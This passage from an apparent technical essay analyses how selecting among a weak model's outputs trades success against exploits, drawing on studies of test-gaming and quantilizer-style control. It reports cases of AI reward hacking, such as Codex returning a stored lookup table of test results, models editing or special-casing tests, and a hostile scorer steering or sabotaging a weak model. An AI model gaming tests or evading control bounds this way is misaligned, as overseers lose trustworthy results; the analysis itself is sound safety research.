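Drawing more candidates makes a top score more likely, but it doesn't change this share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the exact result for a limited number of draws. If the system draws n candidates and picks at random among those the scorer accepts, then in the simplest case:

chance of returning a success = s/(e + s) × [1 − (1 − e − s)^n]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the scorer accepts at least one candidate. It approaches 1 as n grows, so the success rate levels off at s/(e + s), however many candidates the company samples.

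Three invented cases show how much the success rate matters.

| Model and task | Success rate s | Exploit rate e | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, hard task | 50% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Weak model, same hard task | 0.2% | 0.1% | 33% |
| Weak model, easy task | 30% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

On the hard task, the weak model's exploit rate is 20 times lower than the strong model's, but its success rate is 250 times lower, so a third of its top-scoring outputs are exploits. On the easy task, the same exploit rate does little harm because the weak model succeeds so often.

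A quantilizer with a fixed q can hide this problem. At q = 0.1, the top tenth of the weak model's outputs on the hard task contains 1% exploits, 2% successes and 97% failures. Exploits are rare because the system nearly always fails. Best-of-10 gives almost the same result, and drawing more candidates increases exploits and successes together.

| Draws n | Returns an exploit | Returns a success | Returns neither |
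|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 97.0% |
| 100 | 8.7% | 17.3% | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 31.7% | 63.4% | 5.0% |

Suppose a company uses q = 0.1 on 1,000 tasks like this one. It gets 10 exploits, 20 successes and 970 failures, which it can identify by their low scores. If it keeps sampling the weak model until every task has a top score, it ends up with about 333 exploits. If it gives the 970 failed tasks to the strong model instead, it gets about 37 more exploits, or 47 in total. Using the strong model from the start would have produced 38. The low exploit rate at q = 0.1 therefore helps only if the company is willing to leave 970 tasks undone.

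The formula assumes that exploits and correct outputs tie for the top score. If exploits score higher, as with the delivery-date function, strict selection returns only exploits. If they score lower, strict selection can remove them. Iyengar shows that when a system returns the highest-scoring of many candidates, its accuracy approaches the share of correct outputs among those at the very top of the scorer's range.

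That share can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted outputs. One scorer in Iyengar's study was Weaver, which combines several imperfect scorers into one (*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, 2025). On a set of mathematics problems, returning the candidate with the highest Weaver score was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when a candidate only had to satisfy AI judges. On graduate-level science questions, it was correct about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge.

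The formula also assumes that the scorer accepts every correct output. If it doesn't, s must be the share of outputs that are both correct and accepted. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) describes a standard mathematics evaluation that looks for the answer after a fixed phrase, and so marks many correct solutions as wrong. Rejecting correct outputs in this way raises the exploit share unless the scorer also rejects at least as large a fraction of the exploits.

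### The break-even test

The exploit share rises with e/s, the number of exploits per success, so a weak model is safer per accepted result only if its e/s is lower than the strong model's. In the example, the strong model's e/s is 0.04. A weak model that succeeds 0.2% of the time matches this only if its exploit rate is 0.008%, which is 1/250 of the strong model's.

When two models are about equally competent, the one with the lower exploit rate easily passes this test. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 produced about 0.8 exploits for every 100 tasks it completed correctly, compared with about 17 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. V3's advantage in e/s was nearly as large as its advantage in e.

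A large competence gap makes the test much harder to pass. Under Ord's rule and METR's doubling time, a base nine months older than the newest model succeeds 128 times less often on a task that the newest model completes half the time. To pass the test, the base would need an exploit rate that is also more than 128 times lower. Even on Thaman's standard tasks, V3's exploit rate was only 23 times lower than R1-Zero's.

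The test takes less inspection time than directly measuring a very small e. With a pass/fail scorer, only passing outputs can be exploits, so inspectors can skip the rest. By the 3/N rule, finding no exploits in 78 passing outputs would show that the exploit share is below about 3.8%. A model that succeeds 0.2% of the time needs about 39,000 draws to produce 78 passing outputs. At a minute each, inspecting only those 78 takes 78 minutes, while inspecting every draw would take 650 hours. The 78 outputs should come from tasks of similar difficulty.

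### Tests that accept wrong programs

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) asked whether a weaker model that keeps trying until its program passes the tests can match a stronger model that gets one attempt. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python problems with few tests per problem. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then checked whether those programs were correct using extended versions of the benchmarks with many more tests. A program that passes the original tests and fails the extended ones counts as an exploit, even if it results from an honest mistake.

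The researchers collected at least 200 programs per model for each HumanEval problem and 50 for each MBPP problem. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. This relationship was nearly linear across several model families, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and Cohere's Command. Many of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because their passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt.

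Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, fewer than 90% of accepted programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider there. The models in the study are old, and a weak model today might do well on both benchmarks, but the same limit would still apply. A weak model can't catch up by resampling if the fraction of its accepted programs that are correct, s/(e + s), is below the strong model's success rate on a single attempt.

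A better scorer can raise that limit by lowering e. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* reports that smaller models could match larger ones when a combination of imperfect scorers selected their answers. A scorer that never accepts a wrong output, such as a program that checks formal proofs, removes the limit, leaving the compute needed for sampling as the only constraint.

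#### Two meanings of a false-positive rate

Wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass the tests than those from weaker models. Using the HumanEval data from Stroebl and colleagues, Iyengar measured the share of each model's wrong programs that passed the original tests. It ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The ranking of 17 models by this share almost matched their ranking by success rate, with a correlation of 0.97. This is probably because a strong model's wrong programs are often nearly right.

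This seems to contradict the finding about accepted programs, but the two rates have different denominators. If f is the share of wrong outputs that the scorer accepts, then:

e = f × (1 − s)

e/s = f × (1 − s)/s

Suppose Vicuna-7B solves 10% of the problems and GPT-4o solves 85%, and the measured values of f apply to every problem. Vicuna's exploit rate is then 1.4%, lower than GPT-4o's 4.7%, as supporters of the weak model expect. But exploits make up 12% of Vicuna's accepted programs and only 5% of GPT-4o's, so Vicuna fails the break-even test.

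A weak model's errors may also be easier for AI judges to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models that wrote solutions with 15 that judged them. When strong models were wrong, they tended to make an early mistake and reason consistently from it, which led judges to accept the result. Weak models often contradicted themselves, so judges could reject their solutions more easily.

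With reward models, much of this advantage may come from where the cut-off is set. Iyengar compared wrong mathematics answers from two Llama 3.1 models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. With the same cut-off for both, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. With a separate cut-off for each model, set so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 did. The reward models had given the smaller model's answers lower scores whether they were right or wrong. A quantilizer also sets its cut-off relative to the base's own outputs, so it would probably lose this advantage too.

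### Why later acceptances are less reliable

The exploit share on a single task doesn't depend on the number of draws, but the average over many tasks rises with more draws. This is because easy tasks tend to produce an accepted output within a few draws, so further sampling goes to tasks where exploits are more common relative to successes.

Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this, using numbers from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of problems are easy and the rest are hard. Each attempt produces a correct program 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. The exploit share, the fraction of accepted programs that are wrong, is therefore 3.6% on easy problems and 63% on hard ones.

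After one attempt per problem, 56% of problems have a correct accepted program and 11% have a wrong one. With unlimited attempts, these figures rise to 72% and 28%. About 16% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 53% of those accepted later.

Whether more attempts are worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm a wrong program does. In experiments with two Llama 3.1 and two Code Llama models, Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. The best number of attempts was then at most five for each model, even if sampling was free. If the harm is ten times the benefit, then under their simple model it is best to make no attempts with almost every language model they studied. The share of wrong programs rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the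 researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many samples it took to get one answer that an automatic checker accepted and one that it rejected. Human experts then examined the accepted solutions.

| Samples needed | Wrong according to human experts | Wrong according to two AI judges |
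|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 12% and 7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18% and 10% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24% and 13% |

Many of these may be lucky guesses, in which faulty reasoning leads to the right answer. Lucky guesses don't hurt a user who needs only the answer, but Rao and colleagues were choosing training examples for a model, and these would teach it bad reasoning. The AI judges found at most about half of the faulty solutions, so a company that audits its accepted outputs with an AI judge could greatly underestimate the exploit share.

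Wrong patches that pass the tests can far outnumber correct ones in older software for automatic program repair, which generates many candidate patches for a bug and keeps those that pass. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, examined 1,104 sets of possible patches from two such tools. A set typically contained at most one correct patch for a bug, while wrong patches that passed every test were usually orders of magnitude more common. Larger sets contained correct patches for more bugs, but the tools sometimes found correct patches for fewer bugs, partly because a wrong patch passed the tests first.

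*E-APR* (2020) cites a manual evaluation of more than 67,000 patches from repair tools that found only 900 correct, or more than 70 wrong patches for each correct one. A language model knows far more about programming than these tools did, so its e/s should be much lower on ordinary bugs. On a problem far beyond its ability, that knowledge may give it little advantage over them.

### Longer searches in SpecBench

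*SpecBench* extends the comparison from short functions to whole programs. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, whose reference version has about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the held-out tests use those features together. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, while a held-out test does both in one query. A program that follows the specification should pass both kinds of test.

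The difference between the two pass rates tends to grow with program size. It never exceeded 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 points on some tasks over 25,000 lines. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

More searching didn't reliably close the gap. As the agents kept revising their programs and rerunning the visible tests, the typical gap never disappeared, and in the worst tenth of runs it often grew. In an earlier study by the same team, included with the paper, agents tried to speed up code for graphics processors, and the gap between apparent and real success widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

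In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its submission looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored result. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure chose the lookup table because it had the higher visible score, so e/(e + s) would have underestimated the chance of selecting an exploit here.

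These agents revised earlier attempts using test results, so one exploit could carry over into many later versions. A quantilizer that draws its candidates independently doesn't carry exploits over, so its exploit share might not grow in the same way. The average gap in *SpecBench* also differs from an exploit rate because it depends on how many held-out tests each program fails, whereas e counts each program as one exploit or none.

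### Exploits and honest mistakes

*SpecBench* calls the whole gap reward hacking, but its manual inspection suggests that most of it comes from the agents' limited ability. Deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. More often, an agent wrote features as separate pieces that couldn't share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. Weaker models produced more programs of this kind and fewer genuine solutions.

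The mistakes that Stroebl and colleagues examined also look unintentional. In one problem, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also cut off everything after the decimal point. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so the program passed. Other programs failed on empty inputs or ran too slowly on large ones.

Even a strong model under human supervision can leave such a gap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler with continuous human guidance, and its developers tested it on more than 900 valid C programs. In *SpecBench*, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted instead of reporting an error. The developers' test suite did not cover such programs.

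Selection does not distinguish a mistake from a deliberate exploit with the same score, so the exploit rate e has to include both. This matters for the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero because Thaman's rules check for shortcuts, such as copying the grader's answers, and would miss a program that passes the tests but is wrong by mistake. A weak model can rarely take deliberate shortcuts and still have a high e/s because of its mistakes.

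The harm can differ greatly, however. A database that returns an error for a complicated query is annoying, but the user can see that it has failed. A program that silently cuts cents off payments is worse, and an agent that breaks into another company's server may harm people who never used it. A mistake can be serious even if it is unintended. Stroebl and colleagues note that a subtle bug in security-sensitive software can become a vulnerability that attackers can use.

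A company can account for severity by giving each kind of exploit a harm score. Multiplying each kind's rate by its score, adding the results, and dividing by s gives the expected harm per success. Taylor's version of the quantilizer bound already covers scores of this kind.

### Where a weak model could be safer

The case for a weak model is strongest when a severe exploit takes more skill than the task itself. In the earlier break-in example, the strong model managed each step 50% of the time and the weak model 20% of the time, so the strong model was 2.5 times as likely to succeed at each step. If the honest task takes five such steps, the strong model completes it about 98 times as often as the weak model.

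| Difficult steps in the exploit | How much rarer the exploit is with the weak model | Weak model's e/s compared with the strong model's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times | 39 times higher |
| 5 | 98 times | the same |
| 10 | about 9,500 times | 98 times lower |

If both models are equally inclined to exploit loopholes, the weak one has fewer exploits per success only when the exploit takes a larger number of difficult steps than the task. Most known exploits take fewer, because models usually use them to save effort. A difficult exploit makes more sense when the task can't be done honestly, or when one exploit gives access to the answers for many tasks.

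The severity of exploits can then matter more than their frequency. Suppose the strong model succeeds on 50% of attempts, stores the test answers on 2%, and breaks into the server on 0.05%. The weak model succeeds on 0.2% of attempts, stores the answers on 0.1%, and breaks into the server 10,000 times less often than the strong model. The last two columns give total harm, counting each stored answer as 1.

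| Per 1,000 successes | Stored answers | Break-ins | Harm if a break-in counts as 100 | Harm if a break-in counts as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 40 | 1 | 140 | 1,040 |
| Weak model | 500 | 0.025 | 503 | 525 |

The weak model causes less total harm if a break-in is more than about 470 times as bad as a stored answer. That seems plausible for an attack on a hospital or a bank, but not for an agent that opens a forbidden folder on a test machine. The company also has to deal with 500 useless programs for every 1,000 good ones. If inspectors can reliably recognize and discard stored answers, the weak model's advantage becomes much clearer.

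Nobody appears to have measured severe exploits per success for a weak and a strong model on the same tasks. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, which is a difference in the expected direction. But comparing e/s would also require each model's success rate at its assigned work.

A break-in also does its damage earlier than a stored answer does. Discarding a program with stored answers prevents the harm, because the program is harmless until the company uses it. An agent that attacks a server does so while producing its candidate, so the harm occurs even if the system discards that candidate. The bound e/q covers only the selected output, so it doesn't limit these break-ins. Their number depends on the total number of attempts, and a weak model that succeeds 0.2% of the time needs 500 attempts for each success. The table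 includes break-ins from discarded attempts, and the weak model still causes 40 times fewer per success than the strong model. If its break-ins were only 100 times rarer per attempt, instead of 10,000 times, it would cause two and a half times as many per success as the strong model.

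## Long tasks and repeated choices

A model that completes a ten-step task once in 500 attempts gets each step right about 54% of the time, if the steps are equally hard. A system can use this by selecting at every step instead of only among finished outputs. The weak model writes several candidates for the first step, the scorer picks one, and the weak model continues from there. This narrows the competence gap between the weak and the strong model more than any other use of selection, but it also loosens the limit on harm.

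### Eight candidates per step

Suppose a task has ten steps, the weak model does each one correctly half the time, and a single wrong step spoils the result. One attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5^10, or about 0.001. If the model writes eight candidates for each step and a perfect scorer picks a correct one whenever there is one, then:

chance of at least one correct candidate at a step = 1 − 0.5^8 ≈ 0.996

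chance of ten correct steps = (1 − 0.5^8)^10 ≈ 0.96

The model writes 80 steps, as many as in eight complete attempts. Choosing among eight complete attempts would succeed only 0.8% of the time, and reaching 96% would take about 3,300 attempts. Choosing this way is wasteful because an attempt with one bad step is discarded even if its other nine steps are good.

The same method helps with the 12-hour task. A model with a one-hour time horizon would need about 2,800 attempts at the whole task to have an even chance of completing it. But if the task splits into twelve one-hour steps, eight candidates per step give a 95% chance of completing all twelve under Ord's rule.

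Selecting at every step also makes a flawed scorer less damaging. The table assumes that the scorer accepts every correct output and a fraction of the wrong ones, and that the system picks at random from the accepted outputs.

| Share of wrong outputs the scorer accepts | Success with eight candidates per step | Highest success from any number of complete attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 100% |
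| 1% | 87% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% | 1% |
| 25% | 11% | 0.4% |

Correct complete attempts are so rare that if the scorer accepts even 1% of wrong ones, the accepted wrong attempts outnumber the correct ones ten to one. At a single step, correct and wrong candidates are equally common, so the scorer accepts far fewer wrong candidates for each correct one. This comparison assumes that the scorer judges single steps as accurately as finished work, which may not be true.

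The 96% also depends on the steps being equally hard. If the model gets five steps right 90% of the time and the other five only 10% of the time, its average is still 50%, but eight candidates per step give a success rate of 6%. Reaching 96% would take about 46 candidates for each hard step.

### When harm adds up and when it multiplies

Choosing the best of eight samples can make any candidate at most eight times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Whether this also limits the harm from ten such choices depends on how the harm arises.

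Suppose an agent answers ten unrelated customer emails, and each answer has a 0.1% chance of revealing someone's private data. Without selection, the expected number of leaks is 0.01. Selection can raise each answer's chance of a leak to at most 0.8%, so the expected number of leaks is at most 0.08:

expected total harm with selection ≤ 8 × expected total harm of the base

A factor of eight can still matter a lot over many steps. MIRI pointed out that an agent that only has to reach a target might do so by building a maximizer, whereas a quantilizer will avoid handing over its decisions if doing so is unusual in the base distribution. If the weak agent hands its work to a stronger model at 2% of steps, it does so at least once in 18% of ten-step tasks. If the scorer gives hand-offs the highest scores, choosing the best of eight candidates at each step raises this to 80%, and a single hand-off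 may be enough to lose the protection of a weak base.

The limit is much looser when harm depends on a combination of steps. Suppose an agent maintains a company's database, and the scorer ranks each step by how much time or disk space it saves. The agent pauses the nightly backup to speed up maintenance, deletes old copies of the data to free up space, and later rebuilds a table in place instead of working on a duplicate. An experienced administrator might do any one of these things on an ordinary day, but if the agent does all three and the rebuild fails, the company loses the data.

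If the weak model chooses each of these three options one time in eight, independently, it chooses all three in 0.2% of tasks. If a scorer ranks them first, best-of-eight sampling at each step chooses all three in 28% of tasks, and a quantilizer at q = 1/8 does so in every task. An inspector who checked each step separately would find no exploits and report an exploit rate of zero.

With ten steps, selection can multiply the probability of a particular combination by up to eight at each step:

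probability with selection ≤ 8^10 × probability in the base

Because 8^10 is about 1.07 billion, guaranteeing at most a 5% chance of a harmful combination would require the trusted model to produce one less than about once in 21 billion attempts. Showing this by inspection would take about 64 billion attempts with no harmful combination, so the bound is useless in practice.

The table compares selection methods on the original ten-step task, where the model gets each step right half the time. The last column gives the largest factor by which selection can multiply the probability of any complete output, for any scorer.

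| Method | Steps written | Success with a perfect scorer | Largest multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 10 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Best of 8 complete attempts | 80 | 0.8% | 8 |
| Best of 100 complete attempts | 1,000 | 9% | 100 |
| Best of 3,300 complete attempts | 33,000 | 96% | 3,300 |
| Best of 8 at each step | 80 | 96% | about 1 billion |
| Random choice from the best 50 of 100 at each step | 1,000 | 67% | about 1,000 |

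Some loss of protection is unavoidable. Raising success from 0.1% to 96% requires making correct outputs nearly 1,000 times as likely, and a method that can do this can do the same for harmful outputs if the scorer rates them higher. But best-of-eight at each step allows an increase about a million times larger. In return, the company needs much less computation.

The last row is a compromise in which each step is chosen at random from the better half of the candidates. This at most doubles a candidate's probability at each step, so the multiplier for ten steps is 2^10, or 1,024. For the same number of steps written, this method succeeds about seven times as often as choosing among complete attempts. To keep the risk below 5%, the company would still need a base that produces harmful combinations in fewer than about 0.005% of attempts.

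### Repeated games and quantilal control

MIRI's warning about repeated games applies to tasks where an agent makes one choice after another. The billionfold multiplier is one way a quantilizer can behave poorly in such tasks. Taylor considered an easier case, a series of independent games in which scores and costs add up across games. The customer emails are an example of this case, and the factor of eight holds for them.

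The limit of eight requires independent choices as well as harm that adds up across steps. Suppose the weak agent obtains administrator rights in 1% of tasks, usually for a good reason, and its next step then destroys records 2% of the time, or in 0.02% of all tasks. Selection can raise the first probability to 8% and the second to 16%, so the agent could destroy records in up to 1.28% of tasks, 64 times as often as before. The harm still adds up, since all of it happens at one step, but the limit fails because the first choice makes the dangerous situation more common.

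*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) deals with this problem by planning over the whole task. The method treats the task as a Markov decision process, with a finite list of situations, the actions available, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. Each situation has a known score and an unknown penalty that is never negative. The designers know only that the average penalty under the base is at most a fixed amount, which Kosoy sets to 1.

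A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Kosoy calls a policy quantilal if it has the best guaranteed value when the penalties are as bad as this limit allows. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the situation that the policy has made more common by the largest factor. Therefore:

guaranteed value = average score − η × largest ratio

The ratio for a situation is how often the policy is in it, divided by how often the base is. Both frequencies discount later steps by a constant factor per step. The number η is the weight the designers give to harm.

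In the administrator example, a policy that raised the frequency of destroyed records by a factor of 64 would lose 64η. A policy that kept every ratio at or below eight could destroy records in at most 0.16% of tasks, however it divided the risk between the two steps. It could still obtain administrator rights more often if it then made fewer dangerous choices with them.

Kosoy proves that a computer can find an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The algorithm solves a linear optimization problem whose main unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The resulting policy chooses actions based only on the current situation, and it never enters a situation that the base never enters.

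The proof requires total harm to be a sum of penalties for the situations the agent passes through, so a harmful combination counts only if some situation records it. For the database, one situation would have to be "no backup, no old copies and a rebuild in place". Recording ten yes-or-no facts takes 1,024 situations, which a computer can easily handle. Recording which of 1,000 possible outputs the agent chose at each of ten steps takes 10^30 situations.

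If the situations do record everything, limiting how often the agent reaches each final situation is much the same as limiting the probability of each complete output, so the company is nearly back to whole-output selection. The algorithm also needs the probability of every change from one situation to another. A company might know these probabilities for a warehouse robot, but probably not for an agent working on a large software project.

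"Targeted-impact" quantilizing, one of Taylor's variants, could shorten the list of situations. MIRI describes it as requiring low impact only in one specified domain. If the company cared only about the safety of its data, each situation might be defined by little more than which copies exist.

Carey's experiments don't test any of this, although the games have many steps. Carey treated a complete way of playing as one action and ranked each recorded attempt by its score for the whole game.

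### A scorer the designers don't trust

In the weak-model proposal, a strong model may do the ranking, possibly the same one the designers don't trust to write the outputs. For a single choice, the e/q bound still holds because it allows for the worst possible ranking. If one in 1,000 of the weak model's complete outputs is an exploit, a hostile scorer choosing among eight outputs can return an exploit at most 0.8% of the time. The designers can therefore use the strong model's judgement without having to find out what it is trying to achieve.

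The bound doesn't protect the quality of the work. If the weak model is right half the time, all eight candidates will be correct in only 0.4% of cases, and a hostile scorer can pick a wrong one in all the others. The company may notice this sabotage only if it has another way to check the results.

The bound also assumes that the scorer only ranks candidates. If the strong model can edit candidates or write part of the prompt, the outputs no longer come from the base that the inspectors measured. If it can request more candidates until one scores high enough, it is no longer limited to eight.

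This influence can be measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options. A choice among eight options passes at most 3 bits, because 2^3 = 8, and ten such choices pass at most 30. Thirty bits are enough to single out one option among a billion, which matches the earlier billionfold multiplier because 2^30 = 8^10. After 334 choices, the total could reach about 1,000 bits, as much as the 125-byte message in the argument about programs generated by coin tosses. A paragraph of written feedback to the weak model could pass hundreds of bits at once.

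These figures are upper limits on influence and don't measure harm. An honest scorer may pass just as many bits by picking good work, and a hostile one can select only from what the weak model writes. But each selected step becomes part of the prompt for the next, so over a long task a hostile scorer could lead the weak model into situations unlike the ones where inspectors measured its exploit rate, and the rate there could be much higher.

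Choosing at random from the better half passes at most 1 bit per step. The company can also reduce the number of bits passed by selecting only at the steps where the weak model often fails. Suppose the model gets seven of the ten steps right 99% of the time and the other three half the time. Without selection, it succeeds in about 12% of tasks. With eight candidates at the three hard steps only, it succeeds in 92%, the scorer passes at most 9 bits, and the largest multiplier is 512. Selecting at all ten steps would raise success only to 99%, while the multiplier would return to a billion. Limiting selection to the hard steps works only if the company knows in advance which ones they are.

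### What the scorer has to know at each step

A perfect scorer for single steps has to evaluate unfinished work, which is harder than what a test suite does. The twelve tests for the delivery-date function can run only on a finished function, so they can't rank the first step of a repair. There are two quite different ways to score unfinished work.

The scorer can check each step against that step's own goal, such as "find the line that handles leap years". Someone then has to divide the task into steps with clear goals, and the scorer may approve a step that meets its goal but makes a later one impossible. It may also approve steps that are harmful in combination, as in the database example, but scoring each step separately does not favor such combinations.

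Alternatively, the scorer can predict the final score. This helps it avoid dead ends, but any flaw in the final score then affects its choices from the first step. Copying the expected answers passes all twelve tests, while a correct repair passes eleven. A scorer that predicts well would therefore favour opening the file of expected answers, writing a table and returning values from it, all of which programmers also do for good reasons. A better predictor would make honest work succeed more often, but it would also find such paths more reliably when the final score rewards them.

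Steps that change something outside the system are harder still. If the agent proposes eight commands and runs only the selected one, the scorer has to predict what each would do. Running all eight in separate copies of the environment avoids this, but a company can't make copies when the commands affect its customers or another firm's server.

### When the additive assumption is reasonable

A rough test is whether different people could do the steps in any order, without seeing each other's work, and cause the same total harm. Translating unrelated paragraphs and sorting support requests both pass. Answering customer emails passes if the customers are unrelated. It can fail if ten answers concern the same person, because each could give away one harmless detail, and together they could reveal who the person is.

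Software features that work separately often fail when used together. In *SpecBench*, a database that passed every visible test of its separate features failed most of the held-out tests that combined them. A scorer that approved those features one at a time would have missed the problem.

For fully autonomous tasks, *When to use quantilization* recommends imitation and suggests pursuing projects such as factored cognition, which imitates human reasoning. Carey thought such systems could be faster than people but not better at reasoning. A company could apply the same advice to single steps by taking one output, without selecting among several, wherever an action can't be undone. The multiplier at that step would be 1, but the weak model would have to get the step right without help.

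Repeated selection can also change the base. A reader of *When to use quantilization* suggested rewarding teachers whose pupils' test scores pass a threshold. Someone replied that choosing from the top scorers works best if the amount of "counterfeit performance" among the teachers is fixed, but teachers who respond to the measure might exploit it as far as they can. A weak model with fixed parameters can't adapt like this between tasks. But if the company trains it to reproduce its own best-of-eight outputs, as *BOND* does with best-of-n, and then selects among eight again, an output can become up to 64 times as likely as it was in the original model. The company would have to measure the retrained model's exploit rate before treating it as a trusted base.

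## Ways to improve the base, the scorer or the environment

Retraining is only one way to get more useful work out of a weak model. A company can also give the model hints, change its instructions, rank its outputs more carefully or close loopholes in its environment. The value of any such change depends on what it does to exploits and successes together. If the company accepts a chance t of an exploit, the bound e/q requires q to be at least e/t, so the success rate can reach at most:

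s/q = t × s/e

Suppose a weak model succeeds in 0.2% of attempts at a hard task and produces exploits in 0.1%, and the company accepts a 5% chance of an exploit. Selection can then raise the success rate to 10% at most. Halving the weak model's exploit rate or doubling its success rate raises this limit to 20%, but doubling both rates leaves it at 10%.

New hints, instructions, training or tools also make the existing evidence about e out of date, because they change the distribution the outputs come from. Inspectors then have to measure e again. A new scorer doesn't require this, because the bound e/q holds for any ranking.

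### Plans written by a stronger model

A strong model could write a plan for each task for the weak model to carry out. The weak model may then succeed much more often, because it no longer has to find the approach itself. But if inspectors measured e without plans in the prompt, their figure no longer applies. For example, a plan that includes opening the file of expected answers could make a rare exploit common.

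Inspectors could audit the two models together by having the strong model write plans for a sample of tasks and checking what the weak model does with them. The exploit rate they measure for the pair would hold only as long as the strong model keeps writing the same kind of plans. The designers would therefore be relying on the strong model's outputs again, although they chose a weak base because they didn't trust those outputs.

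Having the strong model choose from a fixed list of plans limits this reliance. Suppose engineers write 16 plans, and e averages 0.01% when the weak model receives one of them at random. Even if the strong model always picks the worst plan for the task, e is at most 16 times the average, or 0.16%. With q = 0.1, the bound is 1.6%. Free-form plans have no useful limit of this kind because there are too many possible plans.

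Hints can also supply the skill the weak model lacked. In the earlier break-in example, the weak model managed each difficult step 20% of the time. If a plan doubled this to 40% for every step, the model would complete a five-step task 32 times as often, but a ten-step break-in 1,024 times as often. A plan that covers only the honest task should help much less with the break-in, so general advice on getting past obstacles is riskier than specific advice on the task.

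### Several rounds of selection and training

A company could select mildly, train the weak model on the selected outputs, and repeat, instead of selecting very strictly once. Three rounds at q = 0.1 give the same factor of 1,000 as one round at q = 0.001. The figures in the table are for trained models that reproduce the selected outputs exactly.

| Model | Highest possible success rate | Highest possible exploit rate |
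|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| After one round | 1% | 0.1% |
| After two rounds | 10% | 1% |
| After three rounds | 100% | 10% |

Training saves computation. Selecting the top thousandth takes about 1,000 draws for every task, while each training round takes about ten draws per example, and the trained model can then attempt new tasks with a single draw.

A new audit can keep the upper bound on e from compounding across rounds. If inspectors examine 3,000 outputs after the second round and find no exploits, the 3/N rule puts e below 0.1% instead of just below 1%. The third round can then raise e to at most 1%. Inspectors can also improve the ratio s/e by deleting the exploits they find from the training examples.

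In practice, however, training doesn't reproduce the selected outputs exactly. A model trained on a few programs with stored answers may start storing answers on other tasks too, which could raise e more than tenfold in one round. Selecting by a flawed score and training on the results is a simple form of reinforcement learning. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning on an incomplete test suite changed a model's solutions from mostly honest ones to mostly hacks.

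### A newer model with a low exploit rate

The company could also replace the weak base with a capable model that rarely exploits loopholes. On the harder variants in Thaman's benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 had an exploit rate of 1.2%. If it also succeeds on most attempts, the company doesn't need to select, and the bound is 1.2%, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-V3 at q = 0.1.

However, the company can't argue that a capable model couldn't carry out difficult exploits, so its trust has to rest on the model's measured behaviour. An audit will underestimate e if the model acts differently when it recognizes an evaluation, which Thaman's benchmark wasn't designed to test. A capable model is probably the better choice when the main risk is easy shortcuts, but a worse one when a single skilled attack would be a disaster.

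### Instructions and access to the tests

Changing the prompt is the easiest way to change the base. Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. The loosest asked the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests without modifying them. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to tailor its code to the tests. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. Performance on the original tasks showed no statistically significant difference between prompts, so e fell while s stayed about the same.

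The effect was much smaller on SWE-bench. Replacing a looser prompt with a strict one lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Both are also strong models, and a weak one might follow such instructions less reliably.

Restricting access to the tests had a larger effect on SWE-bench. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them and restored performance on the original tasks. This helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which cheats mainly by editing tests. Models could still write code that recognized a particular test.

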